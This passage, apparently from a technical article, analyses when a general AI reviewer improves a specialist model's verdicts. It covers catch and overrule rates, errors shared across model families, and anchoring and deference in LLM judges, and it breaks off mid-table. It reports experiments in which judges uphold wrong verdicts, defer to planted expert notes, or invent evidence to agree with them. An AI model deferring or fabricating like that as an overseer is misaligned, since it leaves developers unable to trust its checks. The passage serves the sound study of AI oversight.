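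The same arithmetic works for Honor's pair. In every 1,000 moderate cases, the specialist was right on 973 and the pair on 961, so there were 12 more wrong overrules than catches. The specialist made only 27 errors, so there were between 0 and 27 catches and between 12 and 39 wrong overrules. That puts w between about 1.2% and 4.0%, a range that includes 2.8%, the limit above which even a reviewer that caught every error would lower accuracy.

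Correct verdicts rose from 667 to 680 per 1,000 hard cases. The reviewer therefore caught at least 13 of the 333 errors, so c is at least about 3.9%. It could be much higher, because catching all 333 errors and wrongly overruling 320 correct verdicts would produce the same result. For easy cases, c is at least 7.2% and w is at most 6.9%. These ranges are calculated from rounded averages; Li and colleagues did not measure them.

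The averages show that the reviewer mostly upheld the specialist on moderate cases. Judging alone, GPT-4o was right on 546 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 973 for the specialist, so in at least 427 cases the specialist was right and GPT-4o was wrong. During review, GPT-4o wrongly overruled the specialist at most 39 times. It therefore upheld at least 388 correct verdicts that it would have contradicted if it had judged alone. The pair's accuracy of 96.1% thus comes largely from the specialist's verdicts.

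The specialist's reasons may have persuaded GPT-4o on the merits, or this may have been deference. Both would produce these averages.

#### How far to trust the ablation

The ablation's main weakness is that it doesn't count how often the general model caught the specialist's errors and how often it wrongly overruled the specialist. Honor already has a label for every test case, so these counts would be easy to add. The table also has no margins of error. The gain on easy cases is half a point, or five verdicts in 1,000, so it could well be chance.

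All the results come from a single dataset, whose labels Honor's software produced in the same way as the specialist's training labels. This probably overstates the specialist's accuracy, because the specialist has learned to reject the valid but unusual actions that the software mislabels. When a reviewer correctly restores such an action, its reversal is counted as an error. Some of the loss on moderate cases may come from these miscounted reversals, but people would have to check the reversals to find out how much.

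GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer general model could well have a higher catch rate, a lower wrong-overrule rate or both. But a better specialist would also raise the required ratio. When Li and colleagues added operational knowledge to their specialist, it reached 96.1% on hard cases, and at that accuracy the required ratio would be about 25 instead of 2.

### Who is right when the two disagree

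Suppose that the two models judge an action separately and reach opposite verdicts. Since there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one of them is right. Write a for the specialist's accuracy (which is 1 − e) and r for the reviewer's accuracy when it judges alone. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely, the probability that the specialist is right is

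P(specialist right, given disagreement) = a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r].

On moderate cases, the specialist's accuracy (a) is 0.973 and the reviewer's (r) is 0.546. In 1,000 cases, the specialist alone would be right in 973 × 0.454, or about 442, and the reviewer alone in 27 × 0.546, or about 15. The specialist is therefore right in about 97% of disagreements. This is almost the same as its accuracy on all moderate cases, because the reviewer, GPT-4o, does little better than a coin toss on them, so its disagreement adds hardly any information.

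The same formula implies that the specialist is right in about 80% of disagreements on hard cases and 66% on easy ones. The figure is lowest on easy cases because GPT-4o is fairly reliable there, so its disagreement is a reason to doubt the specialist's verdict, but the specialist is still more likely to be right.

Models often share errors, so independence is a strong assumption, but the result for moderate cases hardly depends on it. The specialist is right in 427 more cases than the reviewer. However the errors fall, the cases where only the specialist is right must therefore outnumber those where only the reviewer is right by 427. Even if the reviewer were right in all 27 cases the specialist gets wrong, the specialist would be right in 454 of 481 disagreements, or 94%. Shared errors would push the specialist's share of disagreements above 97%, because they reduce the number of cases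 where only the reviewer is right.

On these figures, GPT-4o would have been right in only about one in five of its disagreements with the specialist on hard cases, so reversing every verdict it disagreed with should have lowered accuracy there too. Accuracy rose instead, so more than half of its actual reversals must have been right, and they can't have been a random sample of its disagreements. GPT-4o may have reversed a verdict only when it found something definite, such as a date that didn't match. Or the specialist's written reason may have exposed the mistake by stating an assumption that GPT-4o could check against the screen. The ablation doesn't separate these explanations.

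### How a weaker reviewer can still help

If a reviewer always replaces the specialist's verdict, the final accuracy is the reviewer's accuracy, so Δ = r − a and a weaker reviewer always lowers accuracy. If the reviewer leaves most verdicts alone, only the cases in which it steps in matter. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when a system hands some of its decisions to a reviewer, accuracy rises if and only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those decisions. In an environmental application, the predicted break-even point was a reviewer accuracy of 93.05%, and the measured one lay between 90% and 95%. That standard is demanding, but it applies only to the cases the reviewer receives, and the reviewer can be much less accurate on the rest.

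Suppose a specialist judges 900 of 1,000 phone actions correctly and a reviewer judges 700 correctly. In 100 of the cases, the verdict depends on comparing a date on the screen with the user's request. The specialist gets 60 of these right and the reviewer gets 90. If the reviewer decides only these 100 cases, the number of correct verdicts rises from 900 to 930, even though the reviewer is 20 percentage points less accurate overall.

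However, the reviewer has to identify the cases it judges better than the specialist. On the other 900 cases, the specialist is right 93% of the time and the reviewer 68%. If the reviewer also takes over about 120 of these, chosen at random, it loses about 30 correct verdicts and the whole gain disappears. This could happen even if it recognised every date case, because it might also see date problems in cases that had none.

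*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured how often one model found another's errors in six different arrangements. The reviewing model caught 35% to 58% of factual errors, but only 9% to 31% of errors that depended on the operational context. A single catch rate averaged over both would hide that the reviewer's objections about facts deserve more attention than its lack of objections about context.

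Reaching the same answer repeatedly may be a sign that a reviewer understands a case. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this with three models on 150 competition mathematics problems. One model tried each problem 16 times, and its most common answer was taken as the original. A helper model then made eight attempts, and its answer replaced the original only if enough of the eight agreed on it. Helpers that were less accurate than the first model spoiled more answers than they fixed when five or six matching attempts were enough, but fixed more than they spoiled when the rule required seven or eight.

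The evidence for that pattern is thin. The changes in accuracy ranged from −1.19 to +0.52 points, and the margins of error included zero at every setting. Under the strictest rule, the weaker helpers changed answers to only two different problems. Ma and Zhang also found no clear case in which combining two models beat using the stronger one alone, and they recommend testing any such combination against the stronger model. In Honor's system, the specialist is the stronger model at every level of difficulty, so the relevant comparison is between the specialist alone and the pair, as shown in the ablation table.

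Instructions can also make a reviewer more or less selective, usually at a price. Yang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B to reconsider its answers in three ways and averaged the results over three tests. The last column here is the error rate above which reconsidering pays, which follows from the break-even condition as w / (c + w):

| Instruction | Wrong answers fixed (c) | Right answers spoiled (w) | Break-even error rate |
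|---|---|---|---|
| Be confident in correct answers | 14.6% | 3.8% | 21% |
| Answer the question again | 29.3% | 9.1% | 24% |
| Look for errors | 48.7% | 32.2% | 40% |

Telling the model to look for errors produced by far the most corrections. It also changed so many correct answers to wrong ones that it would beat simply asking again only if more than 54% of the original answers were wrong. Few developers would deploy a specialist with that error rate. None of the three instructions would suit a specialist that errs on 2.7% of cases. However, these rates come from a small model checking its own work and may not apply to a separate reviewer.

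### Estimating c and w from a labelled sample

To measure the two rates, developers need a sample of cases for which they know the right verdict. They run both models on it and count how many cases fall into each of the four outcomes of a review. Suppose the specialist is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and wrong on 100, and the reviewer reverses 18 of the right verdicts and 30 of the wrong ones. Then w is 2% (18/900), c is 30% (30/100), and review raises accuracy by 1.2 points.

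This is the standard way to measure a diagnostic test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to models that judge other models' answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They describe a judge by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it labels correct, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers it labels incorrect. Their method also applies to a general model checking a specialist if we treat each of the specialist's verdicts as the answer to be judged, and upholding a verdict as labelling it correct. Sensitivity is then 1 − w, and specificity is c.

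When Lee and colleagues calculate margins of error, they add one success and one failure to each count, so a reviewer with no wrong overrules in 20 opportunities gets an estimated w of 1/22, or 4.5%, instead of zero. This is more realistic because 20 cases can't rule out a rate that would badly reduce a good specialist's accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrections based on small labelled samples can become unstable.

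Even 1,000 cases may be too few. In the example above, the net gain of 12 verdicts comes from 48 reversals and has a 95% margin of error of about 14 (1.96 times the square root of 48), so review could still be slightly harmful. Most of the changes in Honor's ablation are about this size, so confirming them would take thousands of cases, or at least a pair that makes few reversals.

#### Where to spend the labels

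When the specialist is accurate, c is hard to estimate because 1,000 random cases may contain only 27 wrong verdicts. But c also matters less. At that 2.7% error rate, a 10-point mistake in c changes the estimate of Δ by only 0.27 points, while a 1-point mistake in w changes it by 0.97. Developers therefore need a precise estimate of w to tell whether review raises accuracy. This takes many right verdicts, which are plentiful when the specialist is accurate.

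To find out whether the pair beats the specialist on a given batch, it's enough to label the cases in which the reviewer reversed the verdict, because upheld verdicts count the same for both. In Honor's moderate cases, the reviewer reversed at most 66 verdicts in every 1,000 (27 catches and 39 wrong overrules), so more than nine tenths of the cases don't need labels.

Labeling only the disagreements saves work but doesn't show how accurate either procedure is, as Bui and Mai found with 48 forecast reports on electricity demand in Singapore. Two ways of producing the answers differed on only five reports, and checking those five showed that the two were equally accurate. Checking all 48 showed that each was right on only eight. Similarly, for a specialist and a reviewer, checking the reversals gives Δ but not c, because calculating c requires knowing how many errors the reviewer let through.

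#### Using the rates on new cases

Once c and w are known, developers can use them to estimate the specialist's error rate on new, unlabelled cases. If the reviewer reverses a share v of all verdicts, rearranging the formula of Lee and colleagues gives

e = (v − w) / (c − w).

If the reviewer reverses 40% of the specialist's wrong verdicts (c) and 2% of its right ones (w), an overall reversal rate of 5% would put the specialist's error rate at about 8%. Lee and colleagues show that this kind of estimate stays valid when the proportion of right and wrong answers changes, as long as c and w stay the same. The estimate is unreliable when c and w are close together. If c were only 10%, a one-point change in the reversal rate would shift the estimated error rate by 12.5 points. For a reviewer that rarely reverses anything, it may be better to label a sample of the specialist's verdicts directly.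 Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between models' answers, and direct labelling gave the more precise estimate in every case with the same number of human labels.

The condition that the rates stay the same is also demanding. Reitich estimated c and w on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, a single pair of rates and a separate pair for each level both gave an average error of 0.8 points. When all the new problems came from a single level, the average error was 7.1 points with the single pair and 3.8 with separate pairs. For judges that react to features such as answer length, Lee and colleagues similarly propose estimating the rates separately within each group, correcting each group's result,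 and then averaging.

Honor's developers would therefore need at least one pair of rates for each level of difficulty, and probably separate pairs for familiar and unseen apps. They would also need to measure these rates with the prompt the system uses. In one of Reitich's tests, a model chose among four candidate answers to each of 200 problems, with the original answer always listed first. Shuffling the answers raised the estimated share of errors fixed from 25.5% to 34.9%, and the share of right answers spoiled from 1.7% to 8.4%. In another test, a model revising 357 working programs broke 28 of them when it worked alone and 100 when it also received material written by a second model.

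## Errors the two models share

When the reviewer reaches the same wrong verdict as the specialist, it does not correct the error. The earlier estimate of which model is right when they disagree assumed that their errors are independent, but language models often misjudge the same cases.

### How agreement can hide shared errors

Suppose that the specialist and the reviewer would each judge 900 of 1,000 actions correctly on their own. The number of the specialist's 100 errors that the reviewer can catch depends on how far their errors overlap. A common measure of this is the phi coefficient, φ. To calculate it, we mark each case 1 if a model got it wrong and 0 if it got it right, and take the correlation between the two models' marks. If both models have the same error rate e, the share of cases that both get wrong is

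e² + φ·e(1 − e).

With e at 10%, this gives the following counts per 1,000 actions:

| φ | Both wrong | Only the specialist wrong | Only the reviewer wrong | Agreement | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 46 | 54 | 54 | 89.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 | 18 | 96.4% | 8.5% |

If the reviewer reverses a verdict only when its own judgement differs, it can catch at most 90% of the specialist's errors in the first row, 54% in the second and 18% in the third. Agreement rises as the catch rate falls, so a developer who tracked only agreement would think the pair was improving. At a φ of 0.8, a verdict that both models support is wrong 8.5% of the time, only slightly below the specialist's 10% error rate without review.

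The overlap also limits how often the reviewer wrongly overrules the specialist, because there are fewer cases in which only the reviewer is wrong. Shared errors therefore make a review useless rather than harmful. They are also hard to find from the two models' own records because, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share.

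### Why models make the same mistakes

An early attempt to measure this for AI oversight came from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the second row of the table above, it is (0.892 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.4. For multiple-choice questions, CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

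Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although they scored 41% and 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across 130 models, more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These models are now old, but more recent measurements also find large overlaps in models' mistakes.

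Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of shared errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, the rate was about 40%. Sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. More accurate models also shared more errors, whoever had built them.

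Shared training data is a likely reason that models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that large models learn from much of the same internet text, and that similar architectures and similar training on human feedback make them even more alike. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but did not test these explanations separately. The correlations probably overstate the problem. If three forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three miss by 70 percentage points in the same direction, however independently they reasoned.

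Judges can also share a tendency to accept output that merely looks right, as the confirm button in the cinema booking did. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checking, describes an experiment in which several model judges wrongly accepted answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. False accept rates averaged 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. All three judges had this weakness despite coming from different companies, though it was much milder in GPT-4o.

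### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Gupta and Joshi also cite *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which found that nine leading models, acting as judges, carry about two effective votes. Kohli gave the models, which came from seven families, 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

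Kohli calculated φ for each of the 36 possible pairs of judges and found an average, φ̄, of 0.391. A formula from survey statistics then converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ̄)

With an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Two judges are equivalent to 1.44, so a second judge with typical overlap adds less than half a vote. Even an unlimited number of judges would not exceed about 2.6.

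All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected, and a unanimous verdict would be wrong 0.02% of the time instead of the observed 9.1%. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

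Better ways of combining the votes recovered very little of this 22-point gap. No weighting can produce the right answer when none of the judges has given it. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy by 0.2 points, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. The best result from a stable method was on another dataset, where inferring each judge's error pattern from the votes closed 10.5% of the gap. A third method, which weights judges by the correlations between their errors, closed 20.6% on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on a different test.

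Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "correct" answer. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the judges had only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, where the right answers are fixed. Asking the judges to reason step by step didn't help, and it raised the average φ on the sentence pairs to 0.456.

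The number of effective votes is also an average over all cases, so it can hide a useful second opinion. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge programs, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running a few tests on the program. The number of effective votes did not measurably change, but accuracy rose by 1.8 points overall and by 11.2 points on the programs that had split the judges four to three. A low number of effective votes is therefore a warning about agreement, but it can't replace measuring the catch rate and wrong-overrule rate of a particular pair.

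### When both models lean towards accepting

Two evaluators can also share a general tendency to approve. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, measured this with 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on how to fix the programs, and the same 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models.

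Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This weakness is easy to miss because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but recognised the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%).

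Combining the judges didn't remove the tendency. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges called invalid raised this to 30.9% and still let through 95.5% of the valid feedback. However, Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. The study covers only one kind of task.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, found similar leniency in a task with a more objective standard. They asked six models to judge database queries, and the researchers checked the queries by running them on ten test databases. Some judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones.

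This matters for a specialist and a reviewer because the overall catch rate doesn't show which errors the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 300 are bad. The specialist accepts 60 of the bad actions and rejects 40 of the 700 good ones. A lenient reviewer reverses 24 of the 40 false rejects but only 12 of the 60 false accepts. It also wrongly overrules 24 of the specialist's 240 correct rejections and 6 of its 660 correct acceptances.

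| | False accepts | False rejects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 60 | 40 | 90.0% |
| After review | 72 | 22 | 90.6% |

Accuracy goes up, but the pair also approves more bad actions. The reviewer is worst at catching the errors that do the most damage in training data, and it adds new ones by turning correct rejections into approvals. Developers who care mainly about false accepts should therefore measure c and w separately for verdicts that accept an action and verdicts that reject one.

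The two models may share a leaning towards plausible taps on Honor's hard cases, which are probably mostly bad actions. The specialist gets 333 of every 1,000 hard cases wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, GPT-4o, which is 33.5% accurate on its own, would have been right on about 112 of those 333. A shared leaning would lower that number. Li and colleagues don't report how often the two models' errors overlap.

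Some checkers are too strict instead. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. (The wrong answers were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot.) Rule-based checkers also tend to reject too much, often because a correct answer is in an unexpected format. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Shu's panel of judges leaned towards rejection as well. It once voted four to three against a correct program, and one of the four had relied on its own faulty derivation of the formula. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, rather than on whether it is a model or a set of rules.

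A stricter reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If a reviewer with AceMath-7B-RM's error rates reversed every verdict it disagreed with in the example above, it would catch about 59 of the 60 false accepts but also reverse about 259 of the 660 correct acceptances.

### Choosing a reviewer from another family

The obvious remedy for shared errors is a reviewer from a different model family. The clearest support comes from comparisons with self-review. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each one. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written the answer itself, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers accepted each model's errors.

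Honor's specialist may also score the agent's mistakes too leniently, since the two share a base model. GPT-4o comes from another company, so it avoids at least that overlap.

The evidence for choosing a judge from a different model family is much weaker than the evidence for avoiding self-review. In Kohli's experiment, the average φ was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest φ, at 0.60. Company names can also be a poor guide to a model's ancestry. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

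Choosing a different kind of model may reduce shared errors more than choosing a different provider. On RewardBench, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. A small tuned specialist and a large general reviewer may differ in a similar way, but Kohli lists the effect of specialist tuning on shared errors as an open question.

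Judges with different designs can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a cheaper and faster type of judge. In 82 of the 83 cases where Jev was confident and wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the labels used to mark these answers wrong may be mistaken, since four judges contradicted them, but the result gives little reason to expect that the language models would have caught Jev's errors.

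Low correlation with the specialist's errors isn't enough, because a reviewer also needs to be accurate. A coin toss is uncorrelated with those errors but would be a terrible reviewer. The open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were less accurate than the leading models, so some of their independence may come from extra mistakes, which would lead a reviewer to overrule the specialist wrongly.

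*VeriHarness* (2026) argues that even the same model can find its own errors if the second pass has a narrower task or new evidence, as when it looks up one disputed claim. Model family therefore gives a developer only a first guess at which reviewer to choose. A more direct test is to take a labelled sample of the specialist's false accepts, have each candidate judge them blind, and count how many it rejects. Each candidate should also judge a sample of the specialist's correct accepts, because a reviewer that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the false ones.

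## Deference: how the specialist's verdict sways the reviewer

A reviewer may reject a bad action when it hasn't seen the specialist's verdict, but uphold the same action after reading that the specialist accepted it. This deference lowers the catch rate even when the two models' own errors don't overlap. It can also help, as it may have in Honor's ablation, where GPT-4o upheld many correct verdicts that it would have contradicted alone.

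### Three reasons for upholding a wrong verdict

In the cinema booking, GPT-4o noticed that the specialist had accepted a click for the wrong date. It could have let the mistake through for any of three reasons:

- It might have anchored on the verdict. Anchoring is the pull of an earlier score or verdict on a later judgement of the same item. GPT-4o would see the wrong date but, starting from "accept", would treat it as a minor flaw.
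- It might have trusted the specialist's stated reasons. If the specialist had written that the screening matched the request, GPT-4o might have taken this as a fact.
- It might have failed to check. After reading that the click was fine, GPT-4o might never have compared the two dates.

Hiding the verdict would prevent anchoring, but it would not help a reviewer that never looks at the date. To tell the reasons apart, developers could take a sample of the specialist's wrong verdicts and have the reviewer judge each case four times, in separate sessions:

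| What the reviewer sees | What a missed error suggests |
|---|---|
| The case alone | A shared error, since there is no verdict to defer to |
| The case and the verdict, described as random | Anchoring, if the reviewer caught the error in the case alone |
| The case and the verdict, with its real source | Trust in the specialist, if the reviewer caught the error when the verdict seemed random |
| The case, the verdict and the specialist's reasons | Trust in the reasons, if the reviewer caught the error without them |

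Repeating the test with an instruction to write down both dates before ruling could show whether the reviewer had failed to check. If the reviewer then catches the errors it had missed, it had not been checking. If it writes both dates correctly and still upholds the click, it checked and then deferred. The sample should also include correct verdicts, because seeing the specialist's verdict may keep the reviewer from wrongly overruling it.

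Published experiments have each covered part of this design. Judging the case alone is the part that developers can least afford to skip, as Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, found when they tested OCR-APT, a published system for detecting computer attacks. In OCR-APT, one model picks out suspicious activity and a language model then writes a report on it. Chaughule and colleagues gave the language model 26 candidates, of which 18 were harmless, and it called all 26 attacks. It did so even after they had removed the wording that presented the candidates as alerts. The language model agreed with every alert, but not because of the alert, since it would have called anything in the test an attack. (They used a small Llama model, not the one the system was built with.)

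### Anchoring on an earlier score

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, the prompt added that the text was a revision. In the third, it also gave an attempt number and a prior score. Without telling the judges, the researchers drew the prior score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it was always a fail and contained no information about the text.

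Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first, and only Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1.

The prior score itself may not have caused the drop, because the third condition also added the attempt number. GPT-4.1 gives mixed evidence of anchoring. On one piece of creative writing, its average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included a prior score, but it made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Anchoring should have a stronger pull when the prior score is further away, so GPT-4.1 may have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text. On a summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 points for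 each extra point in the prior score, as anchoring predicts.

A second experiment more closely resembles a reviewer checking a specialist. A small classifier sorted 441 business messages into three compliance categories and got 222 wrong. Including the classifier's wrong label in the prompt roughly halved GPT-4.1's accuracy on those 222 messages, from 21.6% without the label to 11.3% with it.

Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, each with a false label that the researchers had assigned. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these messages correctly without help, and it switched to the false label on 17 of those 167.

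Every label that GPT-4.1 saw was therefore wrong, so the experiment measures only the harm of showing it a verdict. Without labels, GPT-4.1 contradicted 52 of the classifier's 219 right answers and was correct on about 215 of the 441 messages overall, compared with 219 for the classifier. Seeing correct labels might have prevented many of those 52 errors, but no condition tested this.

### Trust in detailed reasons

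A specialist usually gives reasons for its verdict, and detailed reasons can persuade even when they are wrong. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested this in a simulation of peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One agent, acting as area chair, read a paper, its reviews and the authors' reply, and recommended a decision. A second agent, acting as program chair, read the same material and the recommendation, and made the final decision.

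In one version, two reviews referred to specific content in the paper and two argued for the opposite decision in general terms. When the specific reviews supported the conference's real decision, the program chairs sided with them 86% of the time, while agents that saw only the paper reached that decision 69% of the time. When the specific reviews opposed the real decision, the program chairs sided with them 51% of the time, compared with 31% for agents that saw only the paper. The specific reviews thus shifted decisions their way by 17 percentage points in the first case and 20 in the second. The conference's decision isn't proof of a paper's quality, but the program chairs can't be right to shift toward the specific reviews whichever decision those reviews support.

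Honor's reviewer reads reasons only from the specialist, so trust in reasons would make false rejects harder to catch.

The two chairs also form a small review hierarchy. In another version, three vague reviews opposed the real decision and one specific review supported it. The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. When told to decide independently and to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939. The program chair may have deferred to the area chair, or the two agents may have read the same papers and reviews in the same way. Xie and colleagues did not test a program chair that saw everything except the recommendation, so their results can't separate these explanations.

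### Judges that check and then defer

Tools should protect a reviewer against a misleading verdict, because they let it check the facts itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that could query databases, inspect files, run code or search the web. The judges decided whether another agent had completed a task, and separate automatic checks supplied the right answers.

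Each judge first assessed about 980 attempts without a hint. It then assessed them again with a note in its instructions that a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and confidently reached the opposite conclusion from the judge's. Each verdict was the majority of three runs. A flip is harmful if the note turns a right verdict wrong, and helpful if it turns a wrong verdict right.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
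|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

The most accurate judge, Opus 4.7, was also the easiest to sway, so accuracy in blind tests is a poor guide to how a reviewer will behave once it sees the specialist's verdict. All four judges changed their verdicts more readily when the note was right. They may have weighed the note against the evidence to some extent, but their wrong verdicts may also have been closer calls that any note could have changed.

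#### What the judges did before they flipped

Brown and colleagues had three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare each harmful flip with the same judge's run without the note. The flips fell into three kinds. In over-trust, the judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it. In under-investigation, it stops at the first sign that the note is right. In hallucination, it invents evidence or a requirement to support the note.

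Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful flips by Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Sonnet 4.6. In one example, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, wrote that it deferred to the expert, and failed the agent. Harmful flips by the two open-weight judges were split more evenly among the three kinds.

Under-investigation is a failure to check. In one case, an agent was asked to analyse the records of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 instead. Without a note praising the work, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the real records and rated the work 25% complete. With the note, it made 11 calls, never counted the real records and rated the work 95% complete.

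The Claude judges flipped more often in longer investigations, while the open-weight judges flipped less often in them. These correlations are weak. Long investigations may also result from a conflict between the judge's findings and the note, rather than cause the flip, because the judge needs extra steps to try to reconcile the two.

#### Which notes sway a judge most

Brown and colleagues also varied the note. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the attempt overturned 11% of correct verdicts, averaged across judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the expert's note. On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than a false claim of success did (53% against 14% on web research tasks). The exception was a set of programming tasks, where the figures were 21% and 36%. If the pattern on the other four datasets holds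 for phone agents, a reviewer that sees the verdict will miss more of the specialist's false rejects than of its false accepts.

In a further test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which errors from a fixed list occurred in a failed attempt, given a note claiming that all of them did. When the note was attributed to a "domain expert", Sonnet marked 80% of the errors it had left unmarked when judging alone. When it was attributed to an earlier language-model judge, Sonnet marked 38% of them. A specialist that the prompt presents as a model may influence the reviewer less than an apparent human expert does, but still substantially.

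### A record with missing entries

A researcher invented the false note in Brown and colleagues' experiment, but the misleading verdict in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) comes from an ordinary gap in a record. The judges in this study checked whether an answer cited an internet standard that was still in force. Newer standards sometimes replace older ones and sometimes only update them. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, and in some conditions also a line from a record of replacements.

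Following a good record helped the judges. They caught 47 or 48 of 48 citations of replaced documents with a complete record, and between 31 and 46 from the texts alone. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the record's entries, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The next table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught. The numbers in brackets are false alarms on 48 other documents, which a newer document had updated but not replaced.

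| Judge | Texts only | Record "in force" | Same record, called an unverified note | Same record, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
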